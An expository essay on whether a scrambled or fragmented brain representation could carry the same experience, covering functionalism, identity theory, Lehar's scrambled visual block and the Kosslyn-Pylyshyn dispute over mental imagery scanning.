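# Can a scrambled or fragmented representation carry the same experience?

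## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A digital photograph is a long list of numbers that give the colour of each pixel, and a computer may store that list across several memory chips. Two adjacent pixels can then be stored on different chips, centimetres apart on the circuit board. To display the photograph, the computer works out which chip and address hold the number for each point on the screen, fetches that number and lights the point. The viewer therefore sees no break in a red car whose pixels are split between two chips.

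Philosophers of mind and some vision scientists have asked whether the brain activity that goes with an experience could be scattered without changing the experience. Seeing a red car, for example, goes with a pattern of activity in the brain. Suppose someone moved the parts of that pattern around but kept every connection among them. The vision researcher Steven Lehar (2003), in *Gestalt isomorphism and the primacy of subjective conscious experience*, argued that such an arrangement would keep working even if its elements were scrambled at random. Whether the person would still see a red car, see something else, or see nothing is a separate question. A photograph stored with its pixels scattered is a poor guide to the answer, because the pixels are put back together on a screen for someone to look at. Lehar thinks the brain needs no inner viewer, because information there only has to be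 available to other brain processes.

### Same function and same experience

A *representation* is a state of a brain or machine that stands for something, as a street map stands for streets. It need not look like what it stands for. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagines a robot aeroplane that finds its way from Melbourne to Sydney using an electronic version of a map. We wouldn't expect to find a picture of Australia inside the aeroplane.

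The *functional role* of a state consists of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states. *On Multiple Realization* (2017), on the Blog of the APA, gives the example of a watch, which is a watch because of its function, whatever mechanism it contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple sketch of the role of pain. Bodily injury tends to cause pain. Pain tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the pain, and anxiety. It also makes people wince or moan unless some stronger desire stops them.

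*Phenomenal content* is what an experience is like for the one who has it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) uses the example of the taste of pineapple. Someone who has never eaten pineapple can learn what causes the taste and how people react to it, but still seems to be missing something.

These terms distinguish two claims about a scrambled brain. The claim of same function is that its states play the same functional roles as before, and the claim of same experience is that they also have the same phenomenal content. An engineer could check the claim of same function by giving the brain the same inputs before and after scrambling and comparing the states and outputs that follow. Such a test cannot check the claim of same experience, because even the scrambled person's report that the car looks as red as ever is an output that sameness of function already guarantees.

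So the step from function to experience needs a premise of its own:

1. After the rearrangement, the state plays the same functional role.
2. States with the same functional role have the same phenomenal content.
3. Therefore the state has the same phenomenal content.

Line 3 follows from line 1 only with the help of line 2, and philosophers have long described cases in which line 2 would be false. In the best-known case, a person is in a state that fits the functional definition of seeing red but experiences green. Their experiences are swapped across the whole spectrum, with no effect on their behaviour. It is doubtful that this could happen to a human being, because human colours differ in how they relate to one another and to emotions, so a swap might be detectable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the usual reply, that there could be creatures whose colour experience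 is perfectly symmetrical. In other cases there is no experience at all, as in Ned Block's story of a nation of people who duplicate the organisation of one brain.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker took a position between these. He thought a functional duplicate might have inverted experience but could not lack experience altogether. If he is right, having the same function would guarantee the scrambled person some experience, but not necessarily the same one. Line 2 is a claim about every possible pair of states with the same role, so one exception would make it false.

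### What functionalism and identity theory do with the premise

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain functional role. Hilary Putnam gave this view an exact form in *The nature of mental states* (1975). He described an organism by a "machine table", which lists the probability of each next state and each movement for every combination of a state and a set of sensory inputs. He then proposed, as an empirical hypothesis, that to be in pain is to be in a functional state of this kind. The table does not specify what the organism's inner states are made of or where in the body they occur. Putnam also required that a creature that feels pain not divide into parts that each have the pain-feeling kind of organisation. He added this condition to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain, and it does not limit how far apart a creature's parts may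 lie.

Role functionalists accept line 2, but realiser functionalists need not. Role functionalists identify pain with the property of being in some state that plays the pain role, so the same role means the same pain. Realiser functionalists identify pain with the physical state that fills the role, and use the role only to pick out that state. Smart compares the role to a box labelled "amplifier" in a circuit diagram, which either a valve or a transistor may fill. A realiser functionalist can grant that a state of a scrambled brain fills the same role and still ask whether it is a different physical state.

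Functionalists also differ in how finely they describe a role, so "the same role" is a stricter condition for some than for others. "Wincing after injury" is a coarse description that very different mechanisms could satisfy. Psychofunctionalists take their descriptions from scientific psychology, and these can be much finer. On their view, a creature that matches us only roughly may not share our mental states.

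Identity theory is the view that an experience is a particular physical state or process of the brain. In *Identity Theories*, U. T. Place insists that mental events are the same events as patterns of brain activity and do not merely accompany them. His standard comparison was lightning, which is an electric discharge. Smart drew a consequence that bears directly on scrambling. If a sensation is identical to a brain process, whatever is true of the process is also true of the sensation. So if the process is circular, the sensation is circular too, even though it does not seem circular to us.

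An identity theorist therefore rejects line 2, holding that the states must match in physical kind. *Mind, identity theory of* (Hill, 2019) explains that, on the strict version of the theory, kinds of felt state and kinds of brain state correspond one to one. Rejecting line 2 doesn't settle whether scrambling alters experience, because that depends on which physical features define the kind. A scrambled brain may still qualify if only the chemistry and firing of the cells count, but not if their layout counts too. Smart illustrates the difficulty with two bushes in a hedge clipped into peacocks, which have the same shape until someone looks inside and compares the twigs.

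Some philosophers take a mixed position, treating beliefs as functional states but identifying pains and tastes with brain states. They could say that the scrambled person certainly believes the car is red, and leave open how the red looks to that person. Line 2 could also rest on a law of nature that ties experience to functional role, rather than on an identity between them.

### Multiple realisability and substrate independence

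*Multiple realisability* is the claim that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems. Similarly, a mousetrap can be made from a spring and a bar or from a cage with a falling door. Putnam used the idea to argue against identity theory, which identifies each kind of mental state with a physical-chemical state. He took it as certain that octopuses feel pain. An identity theorist must therefore find a physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses can all be in, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. Since the theory covers every mental state, it would be false if, for example, a mammal and an octopus could both be hungry but the physical state behind the hunger differed.

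David Lewis's reply saves identity theory by making its claims local, so that pain may be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* explains this with lottery numbers. "The winning number is 03" and "the winning number is 61" no longer contradict each other once we add "this week" to one and "last week" to the other. The reply raises a new problem for anyone interested in scrambling, because they then have to decide whether a rearranged human brain still belongs to the human case.

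How common multiple realisation is remains an empirical question. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives memory as a likely example, since humans rely on the hippocampus and bees on quite different structures called mushroom bodies. But he also reports recent doubts about whether many supposed cases are genuine when examined closely.

*Substrate independence* is the claim that experience depends on a system's organisation and not on its material. In the same way, the "copy" command does its job on a phone and on a laptop, though their circuits differ. This is a stronger claim than multiple realisability, which requires only that a kind of state can occur in more than one material. Mousetraps can be made of wood or steel, but that is no reason to expect that any material would work. A kind of state such as memory might also be multiply realisable even if the feel of an experience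 is not.

Both ideas were developed to address changes of material, from neurons to silicon or to the imaginary green slime of Martians. Scrambling, by contrast, can leave the cells as they were and change only their places. Someone who believes that only living neurons can feel therefore has no reason yet to think that moving them would change the experience.

### Two meanings of "functional connectivity"

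Lehar says that a scrambled representation must keep its "functional connectivity" to work. He means the connections through which its parts act on one another, as a switch acts on a lamp. Neuroscientists use the same phrase for a statistical relation in which the activity of two brain areas tends to rise and fall together.

Two things can be correlated without being connected, and connected without being correlated. Church clocks in neighbouring towns strike noon together although neither moves the other, and the activity of two brain areas may be correlated because a third drives both. Conversely, a nerve fibre that carries no signal during a brain scan adds nothing to the correlation, but it still joins two cells and would carry a signal if the first cell fired. From here on, the phrase has Lehar's meaning.

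### Four ways to rearrange a system

Putnam's table assigns a single state to the whole organism at each moment. Scattered parts call for a finer description. Take a set of parts, list the possible states of each, and give each part a rule that fixes its next state from the present states of certain others:

xᵢ(t + 1) = fᵢ(xⱼ(t), xₖ(t), …)

Here xᵢ(t) is the state of part i at time t, fᵢ is part i's rule, and j, k and so on are the parts that part i depends on. The brackets can also include inputs from outside.

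Four lamps on a shelf, numbered 1 to 4 in order, can illustrate this with nearly the smallest possible scrolling picture. At each tick, every lamp does what the lamp before it was doing one tick earlier, with lamp 1 following lamp 4. If only lamp 1 is lit at the start, the light moves along the shelf to lamp 4, then starts again at lamp 1.

**Relocation** moves the parts and lengthens or reroutes the wires so that they join the same parts as before. Suppose the lamps sit on the shelf in the order 3, 1, 4, 2. The light now hops from the second place to the fourth, then to the first and the third. The lamps keep the same states and rules. This holds only if the longer wires do not change the timing, because a signal that arrives a tick late amounts to a different rule. For brains, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on functionalism mentions the suggestion that hormones and other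 features of the body also play a part in the relevant roles. If so, a surgeon who rerouted every nerve fibre could still leave out connections that matter.

**Addressing** replaces the wires with a common memory, which stores the states of the four lamps as numbers, and a program that updates them. To find the next value for lamp 3, the program looks up the number stored for lamp 2. The values still depend on one another, because a change to number 2 will change number 3 at the next tick, but the parts no longer act on one another directly. The numbers stay the same until a processor reads and rewrites them, usually one at a time. The program has to keep the old values until it finishes the round, or it will use lamp 1's new value too early when it updates lamp 2. The photograph stored across several chips is a case of addressing, whereas a representation whose pieces are still connected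 by wires is a case of relocation.

In **playback**, each part repeats its recorded activity without any influence from the others. Suppose each lamp has a timer that replays that lamp's own earlier run. The lamps are in the same places and the same states at the same moments, so a spectator sees the same travelling light. The difference shows only if someone interferes, for example by switching on lamp 3 by hand at the start, along with lamp 1. In the wired ring, lamp 4 then lights at the next tick and two lights go round, while in the playback lamp 4 stays dark until its own timer turns it on. Playback also shows why the difference between the two meanings of functional connectivity matters. As long as nobody interferes, every correlation between the lamps is unchanged, so their connectivity is intact in the neuroscientists' sense, although they have none in Lehar's.

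**Recoding** changes which physical state stands for which value. If a dark lamp means "on" and a lit lamp means "off", a single "on" value moving along the row appears as one dark lamp among three lit ones. The relations among the values stay the same, but the physical states change, and often the mechanism must change too. If only lamp 2 uses the reversed code, the wire from lamp 1 must invert the signal and the wire to lamp 3 must invert it back. Some codes also spread each value over many parts. A Fourier transform, which Lehar discusses, represents all the information in a picture as the strengths of a set of waves. Changing one pixel changes almost every number in the transform, so no single part stands for a single point in the picture.

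These changes can occur together. A computer simulation of a brain usually involves both recoding and addressing, because it turns a neuron's voltage into a number and stores that number in a memory that the whole simulation shares.

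## Lehar's scrambled block of visual space

The idea that a representation could survive scrambling comes from Lehar's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* about how a block on a table looks solid. When we look at the block, we see its faces at definite distances and the empty space around it. Lehar concludes that the brain must build a three-dimensional model of the scene, with a separate value for every point. He admits that neuroscientists know of no plausible mechanism for this. His claim is easier to defend if the model can be scrambled, because then it need not be shaped like a block and its parts need not lie in any order.

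### How much we see, and in what form

Lehar's argument begins with the *psychophysical postulate*, which the German psychologist G. E. Müller published in 1896. As Lehar reports it, an experience cannot contain more information than the brain state that encodes it. His main example is colour. The colours we see vary in hue, intensity and saturation, so the brain needs at least three quantities that can vary independently to encode them. Light has a strength at every frequency, so it can vary in far more ways than the colours we see. Lehar traces the three dimensions of colour to the nervous system rather than to light, since the human retina has three types of colour-sensitive cone.

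The postulate sets a minimum on how much information the brain state must be able to hold. Suppose someone can see a thousand points at once, each in any of eight colours. Picking out one of eight colours takes three yes-or-no answers, so the whole view holds 3,000 bits, and the brain state must have room for at least that many. The postulate doesn't restrict where in the brain those bits lie. Similarly, 3,000 numbered coins, each showing heads or tails, carry the same message whether they are lined up in a row or scattered across a floor.

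Lehar bases his account of the representation's form on the principle of *isomorphism*. The Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler used this principle to claim that an experience and the brain process that goes with it have the same structure. Lehar presents it as an extension of Müller's postulate. He argues that we see each point of a coloured surface in relation to all the others, so the brain must preserve those relations as well as the colours. He imagines an experiment in which people judge which points on a surface look closer together and which lie between which others. If their judgements match the real distances, he says, the brain has a spatial map of the surface. He thinks the result is so obvious that nobody needs to run the experiment.

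The judgements would show that the brain has information about distance in some usable form, but not that cells that represent nearby points are themselves near each other. Lehar agrees, which is why he distinguishes several kinds of isomorphism.

### The block and its distortions

Lehar starts with a cardboard model of solid shapes with painted surfaces, standing in empty space and only as detailed as human vision. A computer could hold the same scene as *voxels*, small cubes of space, each with its own value. Both versions have *structural isomorphism* with the experience, meaning they share its spatial layout. If a block looks nearer than a wall, it is nearer in the model too.

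Next, Lehar flattens the model from front to back, like a carving in low relief. He flattens the measuring grid with it, so the block spans as many gridlines in depth as before and the model still represents a block of full depth. The flattened model has only *topological isomorphism*, meaning that its shape has changed but neighbouring points are still neighbours, and whatever lay between two points still does. Any real material can hold only a limited number of distinct values per millimetre, so this model records depth more coarsely than height or width. Lehar says that if the brain worked like this, we would find it harder to tell one depth from another, but blocks would not look flattened.

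The warped model adds waves to the flattened one, like the folds on the surface of the brain. A line that counts as straight in this model is physically wavy, but the person would not notice, because the gridlines that define straightness are bent too. Like the flattened model, the warped model keeps the neighbour relations.

Müller's postulate rules out a model made of a few flat layers, one for the foreground and others for the background. We see the top of the block recede gradually, and we see the air between the block and the wall. The layers can put the block in front of the wall, but they have no values for the depths along its top or for the air behind it.

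When we see a block slide across the view, its colours must also move together through the model. In a computer that spreads an image over several memory chips, a moving patch of colour that reaches the end of one chip has to continue on the next without a break. A system that manages this has *functional isomorphism*, meaning that it behaves as if it had the layout of what we see, wherever its parts are. It has to preserve the changes that we see objects undergo. For the block, Lehar lists shifting, turning and changing size.

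Finally, Lehar breaks the model up. Its pieces could be separated if wires connected them so that every shift and rotation gave the same result as before. Even individual voxels could be scattered at random if they kept their functional connections. The scrambled block has lost its spatial layout, and voxels that were neighbours are no longer next to each other. It still has one voxel for each point of the scene, and it can still shift, rotate and resize what the voxels represent.

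For Lehar, the only advantage of an orderly layout is that it needs shorter and tidier wires. He calls this a matter of efficiency, not logical necessity, whereas functional isomorphism is "strictly required" to account for what we see. So when Lehar writes elsewhere in the article of a literal replica of the world inside the head, he means a model that may be distorted, as long as it encodes a value for every point and the neighbour relations among those values.

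Lehar credits the functional sense of isomorphism to Köhler. In a commentary, the psychologist Riccardo Luccio objects that Köhler always spoke of structural isomorphism, and quotes him as writing in 1960 that brain processes and experiences probably share their "structural characteristics". On Luccio's account, a brain process has to interact with bordering areas of the brain in the same way that the corresponding experience interacts with the rest of the visual field. He does not seem to mean that the process and the experience have the same shape. A scrambled block would keep its pattern of interactions but change which areas border on which, so it is unclear whether Köhler, as Luccio reads him, would accept it.

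In another commentary, Victor Rosenthal and Yves-Marie Visetti are closer to Lehar. They say that Köhler's theory explicitly referred to a functional topology of the brain in three dimensions. In his reply to Luccio, Lehar discusses whether the Gestalt psychologists believed that we see only an inner copy of the world, but he doesn't answer the point about structural isomorphism. Even if Luccio is right about Köhler, the claim that scrambling preserves function could still be true.

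### A dot on a ring of four cells

We can check that claim with four cells wired like the four lamps on the shelf. This time the places form a ring, with cell 1 at place 1, cell 2 at place 2 and so on, and a dot of activity starts in cell 1. Suppose we then move cell 1 to place 3, cell 2 to place 1, cell 3 to place 4 and cell 4 to place 2. The dot's next step depends on the wires.

| Tick | Before the move | Wires follow the cells | Wires join neighbouring places |
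|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 1, place 1 | cell 1, place 3 | cell 1, place 3 |
| 1 | cell 2, place 2 | cell 2, place 1 | cell 3, place 4 |
| 2 | cell 3, place 3 | cell 3, place 4 | cell 2, place 1 |
| 3 | cell 4, place 4 | cell 4, place 2 | cell 4, place 2 |

If the wires follow the cells, the dot jumps from place to place but still visits the cells in their old order, as the light did when the lamps changed places. If the wires instead connect neighbouring places, the dot moves smoothly round the ring but visits the cells in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. The order of the cells matters more than the order of the places. Suppose, for example, that cells 1 to 4 make a person say "top", "right", "bottom" and "left". With wires that follow the cells, the person still describes a dot going round in a circle, but with wires between neighbouring places, the person says "top, bottom, right, left".

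The same result can be written as an equation. Let *s* be a list of four numbers, one for each place, with 1 where the dot is and 0 elsewhere. Let T be the rule that turns the list at one tick into the list at the next, and let P be the rearrangement that moves each entry to its new place. The scrambled ring then has the list P*s*, and its rule is

T′ = PTP⁻¹

The rule PTP⁻¹, read from right to left, puts the cells back where they were, moves the dot one step, and scrambles the cells again. Over two ticks the rule is PTP⁻¹PTP⁻¹, and the P⁻¹P in the middle cancels to leave PT²P⁻¹. The same cancellation happens over any number of ticks, so the scrambled ring stays in step with the original. When the wires join neighbouring places, the rule for the places is still T, but the rule for the cells becomes P⁻¹TP, which gives the order 1, 3, 2, 4.

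Two dots, or a dot that someone adds halfway through, also behave as they would in the original ring, so relocation passes the interference test that playback fails. The equation holds for any number of cells, whether four or a million, as long as the longer wires deliver their signals on time. Lehar's claim about function is therefore correct for any system whose parts affect one another only through wires.

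### Which cell is first?

If we rename cell 2 as cell 1, cell 3 as cell 2, cell 4 as cell 3 and cell 1 as cell 4, each cell still sends its activity to the next, so the wiring diagram is the same. In symbols, if R is the renaming, then RTR⁻¹ = T. Of the 24 ways to number the cells 1 to 4, four fit the wiring equally well. So if the cells stand for top, right, bottom and left, the wiring doesn't determine which of them stands for top. It also doesn't determine whether the dot is going clockwise, since we can draw the same ring either way round.

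A block of voxels has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the voxels form a cube, all follow the same rules, and have two-way connections to their neighbours. The cube can be rotated onto itself in 24 ways, or 48 if we include mirror images. All of these leave the connections unchanged, so the connections determine which voxels are neighbours but not which way is up. An orderly layout doesn't obviously determine that either, since we see the world upright even though the image on the retina is upside down.

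The natural way to choose among the numberings is by the cells' links to the eyes and muscles. If light from the top of the scene excites cell 1, and activity in cell 1 turns the eyes upward, only one of the four numberings fits. Lehar's model has such links. It uses signals about the position of the eyes, head and body to place visual input according to the direction of gaze, and it has a model of the person's own body at its centre.

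Rosenthal and Visetti would give the body a larger role. They point to Henri Poincaré and Edmund Husserl, who related the dimensions of experienced space to the movements a creature can make, and they complain that Lehar treats the body as just another object in space. If they are right, it was a mistake to study the ring without its links, because a ring that nothing can use to see or act would not yet represent space at all.

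The links determine which cell has the functional role of "top", because that role includes what excites the cell and what it makes the body do. It is less clear that they determine how things look. Dreamers see a world with an up and a down, and Antti Revonsuo, another commentator, points out that their experience is cut off from the surroundings, the current state of the body and behaviour. Lehar also relies on dreams to show that the brain can produce a spatial scene without input from the eyes.

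One answer is that the links still exist while we dream, though they are idle. In that case a connection that carries no signal helps determine what the dreamer sees. Another answer is that the links had their effect earlier, while the dreamer was awake. But then two rings with the same wiring and the same activity could correspond to different experiences because of their histories. Neither answer will appeal to someone who thinks that experience depends only on what is happening in the brain at the time.

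### What the argument proves about experience

Lehar argues that any representation behind our experience of space must have functional isomorphism, and he is right that a scrambled block could have it. But this doesn't show that a scrambled block would give anyone an experience of space. That would follow only if functional isomorphism were also sufficient for the experience, which Lehar doesn't try to show.

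Lehar's wording also changes as the distortions become more severe. He says that the person would not notice if the model were flattened or warped, but he says only that the scrambled block would still represent the scene and transform it correctly. Not noticing a change is also a weaker claim than having the same experience, because if the model functions the same way, the person will report nothing odd whether or not the experience is the same.

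Lehar draws an analogy with software, which cannot determine from the stored data how the chips are arranged on a memory card. The analogy gives us good reason to think that introspection cannot reveal the brain's layout, but no reason to think that the layout makes no difference to experience.

Lehar says that a description of the spatial structure of what we see would make sense to someone blind from birth, but would leave out what colours are like. He also uses the vision scientist Stephen Palmer's distinction between the intrinsic quality of an experience and its relations to other experiences. People can tell one another that orange is more like red than like green, but they can't convey what orange itself is like. Functional isomorphism is about relations, so even if it were enough to give the block its visible shape, whether it also gave the block its colour would remain an open question.

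### Does every point need its own value?

The scrambled block still has one voxel for each point. Some of the commentators doubt that an experience of space requires even this.

The philosopher Dan Lloyd accepts that functional isomorphism is necessary but denies that it leads to a spatial representation. Lehar writes that the spatial look of the world is direct evidence for a spatial representation in the brain. Lloyd suggests replacing "spatial" with "coloured" to show the mistake, since seeing brown coffee does not require anything brown in the brain. He adds that the relations among colours form a three-dimensional figure, the colour solid, although no such solid exists in anyone's head. His example of functional isomorphism without a replica is virtual worlds on the web, which behave like spatial scenes although the computer stores them in non-spatial code.

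Lehar replies that colour and space differ in how much we experience at once. A point on a television screen has one colour at a time, produced by three glowing dots. The colour solid exists only as the range of colours those dots could produce. But when we look at a surface, we see all its points together, each with its own colour. In the thousand-point view, each point takes up 3 bits, and the person sees all 3,000 bits at once.

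This answers the comparison with colour, because it shows that the brain must hold many values at once. It does not show that the values must have a spatial arrangement, and in Lehar's own scrambled voxels they have none. His replies to Lloyd do not mention the virtual worlds.

Lehar comes closest to discussing the virtual worlds in his reply to the vision scientist Niall McLoughlin. McLoughlin suggests that a computer could deal with its surroundings using a short list of objects and their coordinates, with no entries for empty space, and asks who can say what such a computer would experience. Lehar answers with Müller's postulate. He argues that we experience every point of the space around us at once, so a short list would contain less information than the experience does.

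That answer depends on how much we really experience. McLoughlin points out that we get fine detail only where we direct our eyes, and that people are amazed to learn they have a blind spot. Lloyd says that outside the focus of attention he has only an indefinite sense of space, and he cites studies of change blindness, in which people overlook changes in what they are looking at. He also argues that a person needs only one dimension to keep a red circle separate from a green square, since they could be two points on a line. He suggests that this dimension is time, and that the sense of how the body has moved links each glimpse to the next.

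Lehar grants that vision is blurred at the edges, but he says each glimpse appears at its proper place in a surrounding space. He also says Lloyd's account cannot explain dreams, in which there is no outside world to consult. Both he and Lloyd rely largely on how their own experience seems to them, which is weak evidence when their reports conflict.

Another difficulty with the reply to McLoughlin is that a short list can contain as much information as a full array. The phrase "ten thousand empty voxels" carries as much information as ten thousand voxels each marked empty, and a program can rebuild the full array from it. Lehar knows this, since he mentions that image compression works the same way. The list does lack a separate element for each point. Lehar calls a representation with such elements "explicit", and he treats explicitness as part of what Müller's postulate requires. But if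 the postulate is read simply as a limit on the amount of information, it doesn't require explicitness.

Lehar makes the same assumption when he rejects Fourier codes, which store a picture as a set of waves. The psychologist Roger Shepard had suggested that the brain might represent a scene this way. Lehar objects that the world would then look like a Fourier transform, which he calls absurd.

But a Fourier code loses no information, and it can handle movement. In the ring of four cells, it replaces the dot with four waves that complete 0, 1, 2 and 3 cycles around the ring. To move the dot by one place, the system shifts these waves by 0, ¼, ½ and ¾ of a cycle. If F is the step that translates places into waves, the new rule is FTF⁻¹, which has the same form as the rule for the scrambled ring. In this simple case, each wave shifts by its own amount at every tick without affecting the others,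 so the code preserves the ring's behaviour without preserving the connections between its parts.

So if functional isomorphism only means behaving as if the layout were there, the Fourier ring has it. Yet Lehar thinks a Fourier code would show up in how the world looks, while the positions of the voxels would not. He could say that a scrambled voxel still represents a single point of the scene, whereas a wave represents no particular point. The parts do differ in what they represent, but he doesn't explain why that should determine what the person sees when a complete scrambling of the layout does not.

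### Energy patterns and standing waves

Lehar's account of experience makes the scrambled block harder to accept. He is an identity theorist who holds that the mind is the same thing as patterns of energy in the brain, and that we are aware of the spatial structure of those patterns. Scattering the voxels changes that structure, even if the wires preserve everything the voxels do. By the reasoning that Smart applied to circular brain processes, whatever is true of the pattern is also true of the experience. An identity theorist could reply that two patterns are the same kind of experience if their parts act on one another in the same way, wherever the parts lie. But Lehar's remarks about computers and soap bubbles suggest that he would not accept this.

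Lehar says that each logic gate in a digital computer is affected only by its own inputs and outputs, so a computer would have at best a consciousness fragmented among its gates. A push at any point on a soap bubble immediately affects the whole surface. If the bubble had any experience, it would be a unified experience of a sphere under tension. A block with wires between its voxels seems closer to the computer than to the bubble, and this is equally true of scrambled and unscrambled blocks with the same wires. This suggests that the wiring would fragment the experience even without scrambling. Lehar complicates matters by adding that a computer loaded with a model of itself could become conscious of itself, and that the model would appear to it as a computer.

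In his reply to the commentators, Lehar suggests that consciousness might be a standing wave of electrical and chemical activity in the brain, like the vibration of a guitar string between its two fixed ends. The idea appeals to him because such waves start abruptly, as consciousness seems to when we wake up, and because separate vibrations can combine into a larger one. Under anaesthesia, he suggests, the large wave would break up into a million small ones, each perhaps with a fragment of experience. The same journal rejected his later paper on waves in 2008. According to his list of publications, *My Principal Papers*, the paper proposed nonlinear waves as a possible mechanism of perception.

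Whether a standing wave can survive scrambling depends on what carries it. A row of a hundred small weights joined by springs behaves much like a string. Suppose the weights are shuffled, but each is still linked to its old neighbours by devices that pull on it exactly as the springs did. By the same algebra as for the ring, every weight then moves just as before, and the row vibrates at the same frequencies. But the wave no longer has a smooth shape, and the weights rise and fall in no apparent order. The experience has survived if it is the pattern of influence among the weights, but not if it is the shape of the wave in space.

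In a continuous medium, such as water or the air in a flute, each small region acts directly on the regions next to it, without wires or springs that could be rerouted. Moving a region gives it new neighbours and so changes what it does. The same would be true of the electrical fields in the brain that interested Köhler. Scrambling a wave in such a medium without changing its function would require machinery to carry every force between regions that used to be adjacent, and Lehar describes no such machinery.

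Lehar's answer to the psychologist Max Velmans also suggests that the layout has to be real. Velmans compares the brain to a holographic plate, a flat sheet with a fine pattern on it that produces a solid-looking image under the right light. He argues that the cat someone sees is not in that person's brain, just as the image is not in the plate. Lehar replies that the holographic image is a pattern of light waves that occupies a particular region of physical space, and that this is exactly the kind of mechanism to look for in the brain. If we experience a spatial structure, he says, there must be a spatial structure in the brain, not just a code for producing one.

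A scrambled block has no such structure in physical space. Lehar could say that he means "spatial structure" in the functional sense he gave it earlier. But then an unlit plate would do just as well as a lit one if suitable wiring made it behave as if the image were there, and his answer to Velmans would fail.

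## Kosslyn's mental images in computer memory

Wires connect the parts of Lehar's scrambled block. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn and his colleague Steven Shwartz built a model of mental imagery in which a program instead looks up the parts of an image by their addresses in a computer's memory.

Kosslyn argued that the representation behind a mental image is in some respects like a picture. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, replied that nobody had given a good reason to think it differs from the sentence-like code that he took to underlie reasoning. He offered this as a starting assumption and admitted that he didn't quite believe it. They disagreed about format, the kind of code that carries the information, not about whether an array in a computer is conscious. A street map and a list of directions can give the same route in different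 formats.

### Neighbours by arrangement

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Quasi-Pictorial Theory of Imagery, and its Problems* illustrates Kosslyn's theory with the question of whether a fox has pointed ears. In this theory, long-term memory holds a description of a fox. The mind uses the description to build a temporary image in what Kosslyn calls the visual buffer, and another process then inspects the ears. This process can find facts in the image that the description only implies.

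Kosslyn and Shwartz's program draws an image, such as a car, by filling some cells of a grid, the buffer, with letters. Later letters of the alphabet mark older parts of the image, which have faded more. The program can redraw the car at another size, place or angle. It does not include the process that inspects the image.

The car also appears on a screen, but only so that people can see it. The model of the mental image is the array in the computer's memory, and two cells that are side by side on the screen may be far apart in memory. They count as adjacent because the routines that form, transform and inspect the array treat them that way. The theory also allows each cell to hold several symbols, for qualities such as colour and depth, and these could be stored in separate arrays. So an image could be scattered in two ways, with each point stored far from its neighbours and the colour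 of a point stored far from its depth.

Kosslyn calls such an image *depictive*. In a 1994 passage that Pylyshyn quotes, Kosslyn defines a depictive representation as a type of picture that specifies "the locations and values of configurations of points in a space". Each part of the object has a matching part in the representation, and the spatial relations among the parts match too. A depictive representation must also give the object some size and orientation, whereas the sentence "there is a ball on a box" need not.

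The space in this definition doesn't have to be physical. A set of cells forms a *functional space* if the processes that read it make it work as though some points were close together and others far apart. This resembles Lehar's functional isomorphism, but Kosslyn's cells do not act on one another.

### Scanning an imagined map

Functional space was supposed to explain experiments like one that Kosslyn and his colleagues published in 1978. Participants memorised a map of places such as a church, a beach and a tree. They then imagined the map and focused on one place. The experimenter named a second place, and participants pressed a button as soon as they could "see" it in their image. The farther apart the two places were on the map, the longer they took. Many researchers have since found the same thing.

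The result is what we would expect if attention crossed the image at a steady speed. The time before the button press would be

t = a + d/v

where d is the distance between the places, v is the speed of scanning, and a is the time for everything else, such as hearing the name and pressing the button. If v were 10 centimetres a second, for example, a place 20 centimetres away would take one second longer to reach than a place 10 centimetres away. Most researchers concluded that the image itself has distances in it.

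Pylyshyn thinks the times may reflect what people know about maps. On his account, to imagine something is to simulate what it would be like to see it, and people know that looking across a greater distance takes longer. We would expect someone imagining a full performance of the *Minute Waltz* to take about a minute, whatever format the brain uses for music.

He makes the same point with a box that gives out long and short pulses in a regular pattern. An engineer could never find the reason for the pattern by studying the circuits, because the pulses are English words in Morse code and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". The box could produce a quite different pattern if it were sending something else.

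Pylyshyn tested his explanation by changing the task. He and Liam Bannon showed people a real map with a light at each place, and each light went out when the next came on. People then imagined this map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light come on. This time distance had no effect on how long they took. In another experiment, people focused on one place, moved to a second, and gave the compass direction from the second back to the first. They had to attend to the second place to answer, but distance again made no difference.

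Nobody had asked these people to scan. Pylyshyn agrees, and argues that if people can choose whether to scan, the format of the image does not force them to. The experiments show that slower responses over longer distances are poor evidence for a spatial format, since changing the task can make the effect appear or disappear. The format could still be spatial, because someone with a paper map can also choose whether to slide a finger from the church to the beach or lift it and put it down again.

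### Pylyshyn's dilemma

Suppose people do scan, and take longer to go farther. Pylyshyn asks how an array would explain this. We can see the difficulty in an image with a single row of six cells, A to F, with a church in A, a tree in C and a beach in F. The computer stores cells A to F at memory addresses 2, 6, 5, 1, 4 and 3. The table shows how many cells each of three programs reads when it starts at the church and looks for another place.

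| Program | Church to tree | Church to beach |
|---|---|---|
| Goes along the row, one cell at a time | 2 | 5 |
| Goes through the addresses in order | 3 | 1 |
| Jumps straight to the address it wants | 1 | 1 |

All three programs use the same array and find both places. If each reading takes the same time, going along the row gives the result of the 1978 experiment, and jumping gives the result of the experiment with the lights. Going through the addresses makes the beach quicker to reach than the tree, a result nobody has reported. The memory permits all three orders equally, so a programmer who wants to model scanning has to make the program go along the row.

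The programmer could add the same requirement to a representation with no array. For example, the program could store the list "church 0, tree 2, beach 5" and follow a rule that makes it wait one tick for each unit of difference between two numbers. It would then take two ticks to get from the church to the tree and five to get from the church to the beach. These times come from the rule, so they give us no reason to prefer an array to a list.

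If the image lay on a real surface in the brain and something crossed that surface at a steady speed, longer distances would take longer without any extra rule. Kosslyn can therefore explain the times by saying that images occupy real space, but this commits him to something like a picture in the brain. He can avoid that commitment by saying that they occupy only functional space, but functional space alone doesn't explain the times. Pylyshyn allows that an array can simulate a real surface, but then the explanation comes from the surface being simulated. Kosslyn and his colleagues had compared their model to a cathode-ray tube, the kind of screen used in old televisions.

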